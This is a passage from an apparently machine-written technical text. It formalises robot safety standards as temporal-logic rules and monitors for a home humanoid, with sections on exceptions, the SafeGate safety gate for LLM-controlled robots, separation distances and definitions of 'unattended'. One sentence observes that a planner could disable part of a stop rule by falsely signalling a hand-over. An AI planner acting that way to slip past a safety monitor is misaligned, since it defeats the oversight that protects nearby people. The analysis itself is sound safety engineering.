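After a protective stop, the robot gets no command to move until there is a reset. The operator also has to clear the intrusion, so `reset` should count only when the space is empty.

Other standards allow an automatic restart. Jacobs describes one type of collaboration in ISO 10218-2 in which the robot stops when a person enters the workspace and resumes by itself when they leave. The formula for that is simpler:

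`G( in_stop_space → ¬move )`

If the cat walks through the space and the robot then resumes on its own, the robot satisfies this formula but violates the previous one. At home, the automatic version seems better when people and pets are only passing through, as it was for log entry 7. A manual reset is worth the trouble after an emergency stop, because somebody pressed the button for a reason.

The kind of stop also matters, because cutting the humanoid's power would make it collapse. Its safe state is standing in balance. ISO 13482 describes a protective stop as allowing "an orderly cessation of motion", which for the home robot could mean braking gently enough to keep the tea in the cup. The definition sets no time limit, so the designers can enlarge the stop space to allow for gentle braking, like the margin for log entry 7.

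Even a correct formula may not satisfy the clause it formalizes. Standards set minimum performance levels, graded from a to e, for how reliably a control system must carry out a safety function. Jacobs reports that a draft of the first edition of ISO 13482 required level c for the protective stop on a small, slow robot that carries a standing passenger, and level e on larger person carriers. The humanoid has an obstacle stop based on its own laser scanner, but its developers left the stop out of the safety case because they had not established its performance level or independence. A monitor that shares a computer with the home robot's planner would probably have the same problem. It would be useful, but it could not replace the stop that the standard requires.

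### Exceptions

Exceptions to a clause often appear elsewhere in the standard or in another standard. A sentence with "may" can permit what a sentence with "shall" seems to forbid. ISO 13482 defines "allowed contact" as any touching that the manufacturer permits, so a rule against all contact would be too strict. ISO 13482 also takes precedence over the general machinery standards wherever it deviates from them.

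Traffic rules have the same problem. A driver can lose a safe following distance because another car cuts in, and a formula with no exception for this would count the driver as breaking the rule. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes earlier work on Queensland's overtaking rules that handles exceptions and conflicts by setting priorities among the rules.

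SLEEC rules put the exception into the rule itself. The letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, and the format suits care robots. Each rule pairs a trigger with a response, and "unless" introduces the cases that call for something different. An invented rule in this style for the home robot might be:

- When someone enters the stop space, the arm stops, unless the robot is handing that person a drink, in which case the arm may move slowly.

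The short trace below shows what the exception does. The robot is giving the resident her tea when a visiting child comes to look.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resident is in the stop space | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The child is in the stop space | no | no | yes | yes |
| A hand-over to the resident is in progress | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The arm gets a command to move slowly | yes | yes | yes | no |

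Here are three versions of the stop rule, where `other` means anyone except the person receiving the drink:

```
No exception:     G( anyone_in_space → ¬move_arm )
Broad exception:  G( (anyone_in_space ∧ ¬handover) → ¬move_arm )
Exact exception:  G( (other_in_space ∨ (recipient_in_space ∧ ¬handover)) → ¬move_arm )
```

The robot violates the first version at step 1, when the resident reaches for her cup. A shield enforcing that version would freeze the arm every time, so she would never get her tea. The robot never violates the second version, which would let the arm keep moving a hot drink beside the child. The robot violates the third version at step 2, when the child arrives, which is the correct result. The last two formulas differ because of the words "that person" in the English sentence, which are easy to lose when translating it into a formula.

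The exact version needs a second formula to keep the arm slow during the hand-over. If the planner controls `handover`, it can switch off part of the stop rule by signalling a hand-over that isn't happening.

A missing exception can also cause a conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* suggests composing several formalised rules in parallel to find any that may contradict each other. For the home robot, the rule with no exception would conflict with any desired control action that requires the robot to finish handing over the drink.

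### SafeGate

All this takes an engineer some time for each clause. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, a system that automates much of this work for robots that take commands in ordinary language. SafeGate decides whether to accept a command and, if it does, compiles rules for carrying it out.

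A language model first looks for hazards in the command, using descriptions of the scene, the user and the robot's abilities. It checks the task, the environment and the user in turn for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. Consequential hazards are after-effects, such as a box left where someone could trip over it. The model must also list relevant information that it lacks. Obi and colleagues follow ISO 12100 rather than STPA in using "hazard" for a source of harm, such as the hot cup. They call the state in which the cup can scald somebody a "hazardous situation".

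SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template from a library that the researchers wrote by hand. A template contains conditions with variables, which SafeGate replaces with the objects in the command. One of the paper's example commands is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". An invented template for the home robot, filled in for that command, might look like this:

```
Hot drink x for person p, with x = blue_mug and p = daughter
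Invariant:  holding(x) → upright(x)
Guard:      before hand_over(x, p), can_hold(p, x)
Abort:      arm_at_working_speed ∧ distance(p) < 0.9 m
```

The invariant works as in SMOF. A guard must hold before a particular action, and an abort condition must never become true.

SafeGate uses a fixed list of rules to decide whether to allow a command. It rejects a command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It defers if it can't tell whether a severe hazard is preventable, if a hazard has no template, if a critical fact is missing, or if the model is unsure about a critical hazard. Otherwise it authorises the command. In the coffee example, the daughter's age could be a critical missing fact, so the robot would ask for it. If a template is missing, the user has to create one. This default is cautious, but a resident who asks for coffee might have to write a safety specification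 first.

The decision rules are deterministic, but the language model supplies the hazards, the severities and the unknowns. If the model misses a hazard, no rule can apply to it.

For an authorised command, SafeGate combines the filled-in conditions into a contract. It simulates the planner's steps symbolically and rejects the command if repeated attempts to repair the plan fail. While the robot works, a monitor checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both before and after. Any violation halts the robot, and the monitor then blocks all further actions.

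In temporal logic, these conditions are all "always" formulas about a single state, or about an action and the state just before it. A contract therefore can't express "switch the hob off within ten minutes" or "no movement since the last stop without a reset" unless the state includes a timer or a flag. If driving to the living room counts as one action, the checks can also miss someone who steps close to the arm and away again before the next check. The invented abort condition is bound to the daughter, so it doesn't protect her brother running past. A template has to cover everyone near the arm as well as the person in the command.

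Obi and colleagues tested the decision stages on 230 commands. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used the language model GPT-4o. SELP and RoboGuard are existing safety frameworks that rely on constraints and cannot defer.

| Method | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone, with a prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
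| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, with a prompt | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate has the best combination in the first two columns. But the researchers built the benchmark themselves, and zero errors on 100 unsafe commands is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The comparison with SELP is also a little unfair because, as the researchers say, SELP assumes that the commands it receives are safe. SafeGate's advantage over SELP on safe commands was not statistically significant.

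The results for ambiguous commands, in the last column, are more worrying. The right response is to ask for clarification, which SafeGate did for about 13 of 46 commands. The published tables do not show how many of the rest it authorised. GPT-4o with only a prompt asked for clarification on about 42, though it also deferred on nearly half of the safe commands. In a separate simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30 scenarios, including ten with missing information. All 30 called for blocking, so a system that refused everything would have done equally well.

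The paper is weaker evidence about turning standards into rules. Obi and colleagues describe the templates as derived from ISO 13482, but they also say they took inspiration from its framework and did not load the whole standard. They cite sections 5.2 and 5.3 for physical hazards, 5.4 for psychological ones and 5.5 for operational ones. In the 2014 edition, these sections cover battery charging, energy storage, restarting and electrostatic potential. Stress is in 5.9, robot motion in 5.10 and incorrect autonomous decisions in 5.12. Anyone tracing a template back to the standard through these references would reach the wrong clauses.

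The benchmark also does not cover the contracts. Obi and colleagues tried those on a real robot and report that the invariants provided "a useful runtime shield", but they do not say how many violations the monitor caught or missed.

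## Setting thresholds for "too close" and other words of degree

The 0.9 m used in log entry 7, the stop space and the abort condition is invented, and an assessor would ask where it came from. The home robot's other rules also contain words of degree, such as "still hot" for a hob plate or "too long" for a pan somebody has left. An engineer can calculate each threshold from physics, take it from a standard or guideline, or learn it from data.

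The threshold for "too close" can be calculated from physics, because speeds and braking times determine how much room the arm needs. Anyone can check the calculation and repeat it when the brakes wear. A standard is a better source for "still hot". ISO 13732-1 covers how people respond to contact with hot surfaces, so the designers can set a limit without testing on people. "Too long" depends on what is in the pan and how the resident cooks, so records from real kitchens may provide a better threshold than a committee could. But a calculation is only as good as its assumptions, a standard may have been written for a different group of people, and data from normal use contain very few accidents.

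### The separation distance, term by term

ISO (2016) published the usual calculation for "too close" in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The protective separation distance is the shortest distance the specification permits between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula:

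`S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r`

Suppose a person walks towards the home robot at 1.6 m/s while its arm moves towards them at 0.5 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| `S_h` | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.640 |
| `S_r` | How far the arm moves while the robot reacts | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.050 |
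| `S_s` | How far the arm moves while braking | 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.075 |
| `C` | How far part of the body can intrude before the sensor detects it | Assumed: an outstretched arm | 0.850 |
| `Z_d` | Error in the person's measured position | Assumed | 0.100 |
| `Z_r` | Error in the robot's own position | Assumed | 0.010 |
| `S_p` | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.725 |

The walking speed is the constant from ISO 13855, the standard on how fast people approach machines. The braking term uses half the arm's speed, which is the average if the arm slows evenly to zero. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) also makes this simplifying assumption.

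The total is the distance at which the arm must begin stopping, so it corresponds to the 1.5 m at which the rules for log entry 7 start to slow the arm. While the robot reacts and brakes, the gap shrinks by 0.765 m, to 0.96 m. At that distance, allowing for sensor error, an outstretched hand could just be touching the arm. For an arm that has to stop completely, the invented 0.9 m limit and 0.6 m margin were therefore both too small. The limit becomes 0.96 m and the margin becomes 0.765 m.

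The 0.85 m reach allowance makes up half of the total, while the robot's own movement contributes only 0.125 m. Published distances are much shorter when they leave out reach. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 m for an industrial arm moving at 5 m/s, ten times the home robot's speed, but excludes reach and the error in the person's position. Adding 0.85 m for reach would more than quadruple that distance. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) arrives at about 0.8 m for a person at 1.6 m/s, a robot at 0.5 m/s and a stopping time of 0.4 seconds. Walking and braking account for at least 0.74 m of that, which leaves almost nothing for reach.

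The required `C` depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives it as 8(d − 14) mm, where d is the detection capability in millimetres, roughly the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. When d is 30 mm, `C` is 0.13 m. The home robot needs 0.85 m because its camera is assumed to track the torso, so a hand could be an arm's length closer to the robot than the measured distance.

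If the camera tracked hands, `C` could drop to zero. The approach speed would then rise to 2.0 m/s, the ISO 13855 constant for a reaching hand or arm, and the total would be 1.035 m, measured from the nearest hand. The software would have to go back to the longer distance whenever either hand was hidden, for example behind a cupboard door.

### Whether the formula applies to a home

The formula is now part of a full standard. The revised ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), which covers industrial robot applications, includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. The separation distance is in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who uses this method and claims to follow the standard must comply with that annex. The limits for contact between robots and people are in Annex M, which is only informative.

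ISO/TS 15066 remains in force, though ISO has listed it for revision since June 2025. *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, says the first part of the successor will cover biomechanical thresholds for physical contact. An engineer writing a distance rule today should therefore cite Annex L.

Neither document covers the home robot. ISO 10218-2 excludes household products and service robots that the public can approach, and the series assumes that the people near a robot are working adults. ISO notes that the principles of ISO/TS 15066 can be useful elsewhere, so the designers can reasonably borrow the formula, but they can't claim compliance because they used it. They also need to check the constants. A child running at 3 m/s would raise the total to almost 2.3 m. If the robot is driving, the 0.5 m/s has to include the speed of its base. If the arm takes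 0.5 seconds to stop because it is holding a full cup, the distance grows from 1.725 m to about 2.1 m.

Even the original distance is large for a small kitchen. Suppose it is rounded up to 1.75 m and the robot stands in the middle of a 2.4 m by 1.8 m floor. The corners are only 1.5 m away, so the arm has to stop whenever anyone is in the room, including when the resident comes for her tea.

If the arm slows to 0.25 m/s with the same braking force, the required distance is still 1.40 m. Even the slowest movement requires 1.12 m, because the person can take part of a step before the robot reacts, and the allowances for reach and error don't depend on the arm's speed.

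Better measurement helps more, and the specification allows the robot to use the person's measured speed instead of the constant. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) say in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that assuming a constant human speed causes unnecessary stops. Their controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and robot will get. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that let a robot keep working with a person only about 0.2 m away, provided that it measures the person's pose continuously. That is difficult in a home, where chairs and open fridge doors can hide part of the person.

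### Why a hand-over needs another rule

No separation distance works for handing over a cup, because the hand and the cup have to meet. Reducing the threshold to 0.1 m during the hand-over would not protect anyone, since a hand moving at 2 m/s covers that distance in 0.05 seconds, before the robot has reacted.

The rule for a hand-over should instead limit what happens on contact. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains the difference between the two methods in ISO/TS 15066. Speed and separation monitoring doesn't allow contact. Power and force limiting does, but caps the robot's speed towards the person. The cap depends on the robot's mass and shape and on tables of the greatest permissible force and pressure. For the home robot, the combined rules could be:

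```
Everyone else:           G( distance_to_others < 1.75 m → stop_arm )
Recipient, normally:     G( (distance_to_recipient < 1.75 m ∧ ¬handover) → stop_arm )
Recipient, at hand-over: G( handover → (hand_speed ≤ v_max ∧ contact_force ≤ f_max) )
```

The last line gives the formula that was missing from the exception for hand-overs. Its limits on force and pressure have to come from contact data for the body parts the arm might touch, and those data should suit a frail person. A nudge too gentle to bruise anyone can still spill hot tea, so the robot's rule on tilt and acceleration has to apply during a hand-over as well.

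### Learning thresholds for an insulin pump

Engineers can set a separation distance because a few numbers describe braking, but the human body is harder to describe. An artificial pancreas measures a patient's blood glucose, calculates an insulin dose and delivers it through a pump. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death, and too little damages tissue over time, but the dose that is too high differs between patients.

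Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, developed a monitor for an artificial pancreas from a hazard analysis without choosing the thresholds in advance. They started from STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, and listed the hazardous combinations of context and command, much as in Thomas's context tables. At this stage, the analyst can leave the limits of each context open by writing a symbol in place of each number.

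The result was 12 rules in STL. The controller has four commands, which decrease, increase, stop or maintain the insulin. Most contexts combine the glucose level, the insulin on board (insulin already delivered and still active), and whether each is rising or falling. The first rule, in slightly simplified notation, is:

`G( (glucose > target ∧ glucose rising ∧ insulin falling ∧ insulin < β1) → ¬decrease )`

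When glucose is above target and rising, and active insulin is falling and already below β1, the controller must not reduce the dose. Eleven of the 12 rules follow this pattern, which is the same as UCA-1's. The other requires the controller to stop insulin when glucose falls below a threshold. Each rule has one open threshold, which applies to active insulin in the eleven and to glucose in the other.

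The learning step uses a trace's STL robustness value, which is the margin by which the trace satisfies or violates the formula. The value is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it. For `distance ≥ 1.75 m`, the value at each step is the distance minus 1.75 m. "Always" takes the lowest value on the trace and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. If a person's distance over four steps is 2.6, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.3 m, then `G( distance ≥ 1.75 m )` has a robustness of 0.15 m. If the third reading were 1.6 m, the robustness would be −0.15 m. When a formula combines a distance with a speed, the engineer has to scale them first. Otherwise, "or" compares metres with metres per second.

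To learn a threshold β for a condition such as "insulin on board is at least β", Zhou and colleagues take traces that ended in a hazard and calculate r, the insulin on board minus β. A negative r means the rule would miss that hazardous trace. A large positive r means the threshold is lower than necessary, so the rule probably catches harmless traces too. The program searches for a β that keeps r small without letting it go below zero. Suppose three hazardous traces had 3.1, 3.4 and 4.0 units of insulin on board. Thresholds of 3.0 and 2.0 would both cover all three, but 2.0 would also forbid many harmless commands.

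The program minimises the function e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r)), which is lowest at about r = 0.5. Its value is about 1.2 for a hazardous trace 2 units on the covered side of the threshold and about 5.4 for one 2 units on the missed side, so it penalises a missed hazard more than a loose threshold.

Few patients have hazardous traces, and producing more would be unethical, so the researchers used simulation. They injected faults into the controller's software, for instance by freezing a variable or setting it to zero or its maximum. They simulated 20 patients, ten in the Glucosym simulator and ten in the UVA-Padova simulator, and ran 882 faulty scenarios of about 12 hours for each patient. About a third of the Glucosym runs led to a hazard, as did a somewhat larger share of the UVA-Padova runs.

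They compared the finished monitor with one that used the same rules without learned thresholds, and with one based on general medical guidelines. The guideline monitor checks, for example, that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL and doesn't change too quickly. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls as false alarms or missed hazards increase.

| Simulator | Monitor | False alarms | Missed hazards | F1 |
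|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucosym | Medical guidelines | 2% | 32% | 0.73 |
| Glucosym | Rules without learned thresholds | 1% | 21% | 0.84 |
| Glucosym | Rules with learned thresholds | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0.97 |
| UVA-Padova | Medical guidelines | 99% | 0% | 0.41 |
| UVA-Padova | Rules without learned thresholds | 5% | Under 1% | 0.87 |
| UVA-Padova | Rules with learned thresholds | Under 1% | 2% | 0.98 |

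The two versions of the same rules differ only in their thresholds, so comparing them shows the effect of learning those thresholds. Learning helped in both simulators, though in UVA-Padova it reduced false alarms but led to a few more missed hazards. The guideline monitor differs in its rules as well as its thresholds. Its 99% false alarm rate probably means that one of its limits doesn't suit UVA-Padova, so the result isn't a fair test of medical guidelines.

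The percentages are based on single samples, taken every five minutes. The monitor with learned thresholds still raised a false alarm in 10 to 12% of hazard-free runs. A home robot that checks its rules ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate that looks negligible per check could keep stopping the arm all day.

Learned thresholds also don't transfer well from one person to another. Zhou and colleagues tested thresholds learned from 70% of the patients on the remaining 30%. For the three patients whose results they print, the monitor missed 21% to 28% of hazards, compared with 2% or less when it used each patient's own thresholds. A robot that learned "too close" in one household might do just as badly in the next. Training only on fault-free runs also worked less well than training on both fault-free and faulty runs, and the resulting monitor gave no alert in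 9% of hazardous simulations.

All of this assumes that the sensor readings are free of faults or that some other mechanism protects them. The injected faults affect the controller, while the monitor receives the true glucose level. For the home robot, this means assuming that the camera never loses track of anyone. If it reports a person at 2.5 m who is really at 1.2 m, no learned threshold will help. The separation distance includes a term for ordinary measurement error, `Z_d`, but this doesn't cover a person the camera has missed entirely. The simulated patients also didn't eat or exercise during the runs, and the test faults came from the same program as the training faults.

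For the home robot, this approach suits UCA-2 better than log entry 7. The designers could heat pans of soup, rice and oil on a test hob, note when each becomes dangerous, and set the switch-off deadline below the shortest of those times. The 600 seconds used so far might be far too long for oil.

### Borderline cases

Whatever method an engineer uses to arrive at 1.75 m, someone can object that the cut-off is arbitrary. The arm works at full speed when the person is at 1.76 m and stops at 1.74 m, yet 2 cm makes no difference to anyone's safety, and a camera with an error of 10 cm can't measure it. The same objection applies to 1.74 m and every smaller distance.

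Although the objection is right about the 2 cm, some thresholds are better than others, because 0.3 m is clearly too close to a moving arm and 4 m clearly isn't. An engineer has to decide whether to treat the unclear cases as too close, and then make as little as possible depend on the exact number.

For log entry 7, unclear cases should count as too close, so 1.725 m rounds up to 1.75 m rather than down to 1.7 m. The engineer should declare this choice, because it isn't always obvious which side is cautious. For example, both too much and too little insulin are dangerous. Zhou and colleagues also tested a decision-tree monitor that missed almost no hazards but raised many false alarms. When each monitor was allowed to correct the dose, the decision tree's false alarms caused 227 new hazards, compared with eight for the monitor with learned thresholds. Braking hard can also create a new hazard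 when a robot is carrying a full cup of tea.

Log entry 7 already has a remedy for people who stay near the boundary, which is to let the arm speed up again only at a greater distance. Engineers call this hysteresis. *Speed and Separation Monitoring using on-robot Time--of--Flight laser--ranging sensor arrays* (2019) adds a recovery distance for this purpose, to avoid sudden increases in speed when the robot returns to normal operation. Suppose someone stands still and the camera reads 1.78, 1.73, 1.77, 1.72, 1.79 and 1.74 m. With a single threshold at 1.75 m, the arm gets three commands to stop in just over half a second. If it may resume only at 1.95 m, it gets one and stays still. The rule needs a memory, which the "since" operator provides:

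`G( ((distance < 1.95 m) S (distance < 1.75 m)) → stop_arm )`

Once the person comes within 1.75 m, the arm must stay stopped until they are more than 1.95 m away. The 0.2 m gap matches the assumed sensor error of 0.1 m in either direction, so noise alone shouldn't restart the arm.

A graded response removes the jump altogether. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, describe factory robots whose speed rises in a straight line from zero at the edge of an inner field to full speed at the edge of an outer one. More elaborate curves are possible, but a safety assessor can easily understand a straight line. For the home robot, the line could run from zero at 1.15 m to 0.5 m/s at 1.75 m:

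`allowed speed = 0.5 m/s × (distance − 1.15 m) / 0.6 m`

This satisfies the separation formula at every distance in between, if the arm's braking force stays the same. Each centimetre of distance now changes the speed by about 8 mm/s, so it hardly matters whether the upper end is at 1.74 or 1.76 m. A graded response also lets the arm move slowly in the corners of the small kitchen. Some commands can't be graded, such as releasing a cup, because a gripper that opens halfway drops it.

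### What moving a threshold costs

Bajrami and colleagues also show how data can help choose between thresholds that physics already allows. A large protective field lets the robot move fast, but passers-by keep walking into it, and the robot stops and restarts each time. A small field causes fewer stops but forces the robot to move more slowly. The best size depends on how many people pass by, which nobody knows when the robot is installed.

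The researchers recorded where people walked over several shifts and replayed the recordings against each permissible field size. A program counted the stops each size would have caused, then weighed the time lost to stops against the time lost to slower movement. For one cell, it recommended reducing the distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells in the trial, but confidentiality agreements kept most of the data out of the paper. A safety engineer reviews the program's proposal, so a camera error can make the proposal worse without making the cell less safe.

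The same replay would work for the home robot. Suppose its designers record 500 occasions when somebody comes near the moving arm, and on 20 of these the person goes on to reach into its path. These invented counts show what each threshold would have done with the arm at 0.5 m/s:

| Stop the arm at | Missed hazards, out of 20 | Needless stops, out of 480 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 m | 5 | 60 |
| 1.45 m | 1 | 170 |
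| 1.75 m | 0 | 310 |

Moving the threshold from 1.45 m to 1.75 m prevents one missed hazard and adds 140 needless stops. Most people would accept that if the hazard is a scald, but residents have to live with the stops, and some will look for a way to switch the rule off. The zero in the last row is weak evidence by itself, because 20 cases without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%, so the calculation is a better reason to trust 1.75 m.

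If 310 stops are too many, the designers can use the 1.45 m threshold and avoid the missed hazard by limiting the arm's speed to about 0.28 m/s, the fastest the separation formula permits at that distance. The tea would arrive a little later, but the arm would stop for 170 passers-by instead of 310.

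## Defining "unattended" and other words about people

UCA-1 depends on the word "unattended", which has no agreed measure. Engineers can argue about whether "too close" should mean 1.45 m or 1.75 m, but they agree that it is a distance. Distance doesn't determine whether a hob is unattended, because someone can stand beside it without paying attention or watch it carefully from the doorway.

Fire statistics also use the word "unattended". The Paper's *December is a leading month for U.S. home fires* (2025) cites National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) figures showing that unattended equipment was a factor in 25% of reported home cooking fires between 2020 and 2024, and in 43% of the deaths they caused. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Cheat Sheet Factors Contributing to Ignition*, a list of codes for fire reports, includes "Equipment unattended" as code 53 but gives no distance or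 time, so whoever fills in the report has to judge whether the code applies. A fire officer can make that judgment after talking to the household, but the home robot has to decide whether equipment would be unattended before it goes through the door.

### Three working definitions

The fullest definition comes from American transport law, which normally requires a lorry carrying explosives to be attended at all times. Under the federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, a lorry is attended when the person in charge is on it, awake and out of the sleeper berth, or is within 100 feet (about 30 m) with an unobstructed view of it. Someone else can take over if the carrier has designated them and instructed them in the emergency procedures, and if they know what the cargo is and have the authority, means and ability to move the lorry.

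An engineer can put most of the same questions about a hob:

- Who can attend to it?
- Where do they have to be?
- Are they awake, do they know the zone is on, and could they switch it off?
- For how long may they look away?

The lorry rule sets no time limit for looking away, but PETS 2006, a benchmark for surveillance software, does include a time limit. It is a set of staged scenes, filmed at a British railway station, in which actors sometimes leave their luggage behind. *Detecting Abandoned Luggage Items in a Public Space* (Smith, Quelhas and Gatica-Perez, 2006) explains the benchmark's rule. The owner is the person who enters the scene with the bag. The bag is attended while the owner is within 2 m, unattended beyond 2 m and abandoned beyond 3 m. The software should give a warning once the bag has been unattended for 30 seconds, and an alarm once it has been abandoned for 30 seconds.

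A programmer can implement that definition, and the software that Smith and colleagues wrote detected the left luggage in all but one of the seven scenes. But the definition counts luggage as attended only if its owner stays nearby. In one scene, a man sets down his suitcase, a second man joins him, and the owner walks off while the second man stays beside the case. The benchmark treats the case as abandoned. That makes sense at a station, where the second man may be a stranger, but in a kitchen people often leave a pan of soup in someone else's care.

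Fire-safety advice on leaving food unattended depends on the cooking method. The Town of Norfolk's *Cooking Safety* (2025) tells people to stay in the kitchen while frying, boiling, grilling or broiling, and to turn off the stove if they leave even briefly. For simmering, baking and roasting, they only need to stay in the home and check the food regularly. An older American advice page, *Cooking Fire Safety*, puts boiling in the second group instead. Neither page specifies how often to check the food.

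These definitions apply to four hard cases as follows. For the luggage rule, the "owner" of a hob zone is the person who switched it on. The sofa stands just outside the open kitchen door, 1.9 m from the hob.

| Case | Luggage rule | Lorry rule | Advice for frying | Advice for simmering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cook is asleep on the sofa | Attended | Unattended | Unattended | Unattended |
| The cook has gone out, and a child of five is at the kitchen table | Unattended | Unattended | Unattended | Unattended |
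| The cook is on the phone in the next room, behind a wall and 5 m away | Unattended | Unattended | Unattended | Attended, if she keeps checking |
| The cook has gone out, and a neighbour is watching the pan | Unattended | Attended, if instructed and able to act | Unclear | Unclear |

The first row shows the danger of using distance alone. According to NFPA, more than a quarter of the people killed by cooking fires were asleep when they were fatally injured, though not all of them will have been the cook.

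All four definitions classify the child correctly, but only because each depends on who the person is. If "the owner" were simplified to "anyone", the child at the table would count as attending to the hob. An engineer will be tempted to make this simplification because detecting a person is much easier than identifying one. Smith and colleagues' tracker could not distinguish people from bags, and it sometimes swapped their identities.

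### Whether the robot itself can count

There is a surprisingly good case for counting the robot as an attendant under the lorry rule. J. J. Keller's *Attendance and surveillance of motor vehicles* includes official guidance that the operator of a fuel stop can stand in for the driver if the operator can perform the required functions. The home robot knows which zones are on and can switch them off by radio, and its owner can designate it as the attendant. It can't lift a burning pan off the heat, but that may not matter much, since NFPA found that more than half of the non-fatal injuries in cooking fires happened when people tried to control the fire themselves.

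Even so, the robot should not count as attending in UCA-1. If it did, the rule would never block a command to leave, which is why the rule missed the violation in the earlier trace. UCA-1 exists because the robot is a useful backup when no person is watching, so `attended` has to refer only to people. The robot's ability to switch off a zone belongs in UCA-2.

### Measuring the pan instead of the person

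The European standard for automatic hob shut-off devices, often called stove guards, makes little use of the word "unattended". The standard is EN 50615, *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2015), published by the standards body CENELEC. It allows the devices to use motion detectors, but its tests concern hot oil, not whether anyone is watching it.

Safera's *What is EN 50615*, a manufacturer's account, describes the tests for devices that cut the power before a fire starts. The tester heats a pot of oil at full power, with tall empty pots on the other zones to block the sensors' view. The device must cut the power before the oil reaches 330 °C, and the oil must not ignite in the following ten minutes, while the hob is still hot. According to Fire Safety Search, the condition for those ten minutes is that the temperature stays at or below 350 °C. The exact limit is in clause 11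 of the standard. In a separate test for false alarms, the alarm must not go off before the oil reaches 200 °C.

These devices seem to work well on oil. Hostikka, Jhatial and Aatamila (2023), in *Exploring the thermal characteristics, ignitions and heat release of oils*, tried two of them, one supplied by Safera, on three electric hobs. Both gave the alarm before any of the oil ignited. When the fuel was a pizza box or a pot holder lying on the hob, the alarm was sometimes late because the object hid the hot surface from the sensors. In one of these tests it never came. The researchers had disabled the power cut-off to time the fires, so the tests don't show how many the devices would have prevented.

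The 600 seconds in UCA-2 is also far too long, given the ignition times. Starting with a cold pan at full power, oil and butter took an average of 218 seconds to ignite on the induction hob and 372 seconds on the ceramic one. Two ignitions in a carbon-steel pan on the induction hob took an average of 157 seconds. Only 42 of the 121 tests with oil or butter ended in a fire, and rice and pea soup never ignited. A deadline of 120 seconds would be easier to defend, but even that could be too long if the pan is already hot when the cook walks away.

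So the home robot's kitchen should have a stove guard, whatever formulas the robot uses. Since 2012, Norwegian law has required one in new kitchens with electric hobs. UCA-1 is still worth having because a guard doesn't cover every hazard. CENELEC's standard requires the instructions to warn that such devices "will not detect all possible hazards due to different cooking habits". CENELEC's draft amendment, *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2026), adds that smoke and toxic gases can be dangerous without any fire, and that the standard does not yet consider them.

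### A proxy and its two errors

A proxy is something the robot can measure that stands in for something it can't. A common proxy for "unattended" is that nothing has moved in the kitchen for N minutes. It can lead to a missed case, where the monitor classifies an unattended hob as attended, or a false alarm, where it classifies an attended hob as unattended.

Suppose the designers fit a motion sensor and record 300 occasions when a zone is on. On 60 of them the cook leaves the hob unattended, and on the other 240 somebody attends to it throughout. A case counts as missed if the monitor has not reported it within 120 seconds of the cook leaving. These counts are invented:

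| N | Missed, out of 60 | False alarms, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a minute | 9 | 130 |
| 1 minute | 12 | 70 |
| 5 minutes | 60 | 10 |

With N at five minutes, the monitor misses every case, because the cook's departure counts as a movement and the first possible report comes five minutes later. With N at one minute, the monitor reports 118 unattended hobs, and 48 of those reports are correct. Most of the false alarms come from people who stand still, for example to read a recipe.

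Reducing N further hardly helps with the missed cases, because in nine of them something else kept moving, such as the cat, a child or the robot's own arm. Those nine need a different proxy. The robot could look for signs that somebody is tending the hob, such as turning a knob or stirring a pan. This proxy has errors too, since an attended soup can simmer for ten minutes without anyone touching it.

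How much an error matters depends on the rule that uses the proxy. A false alarm in UCA-1 keeps the robot in the kitchen a little longer. In UCA-2, it makes the robot switch off the heat while somebody is cooking dinner, and with N at one minute that would happen on 70 occasions out of 240. It would be reasonable to use a cautious proxy for UCA-1 and to have the robot speak up before it acts on UCA-2.

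### When the answer is "unknown"

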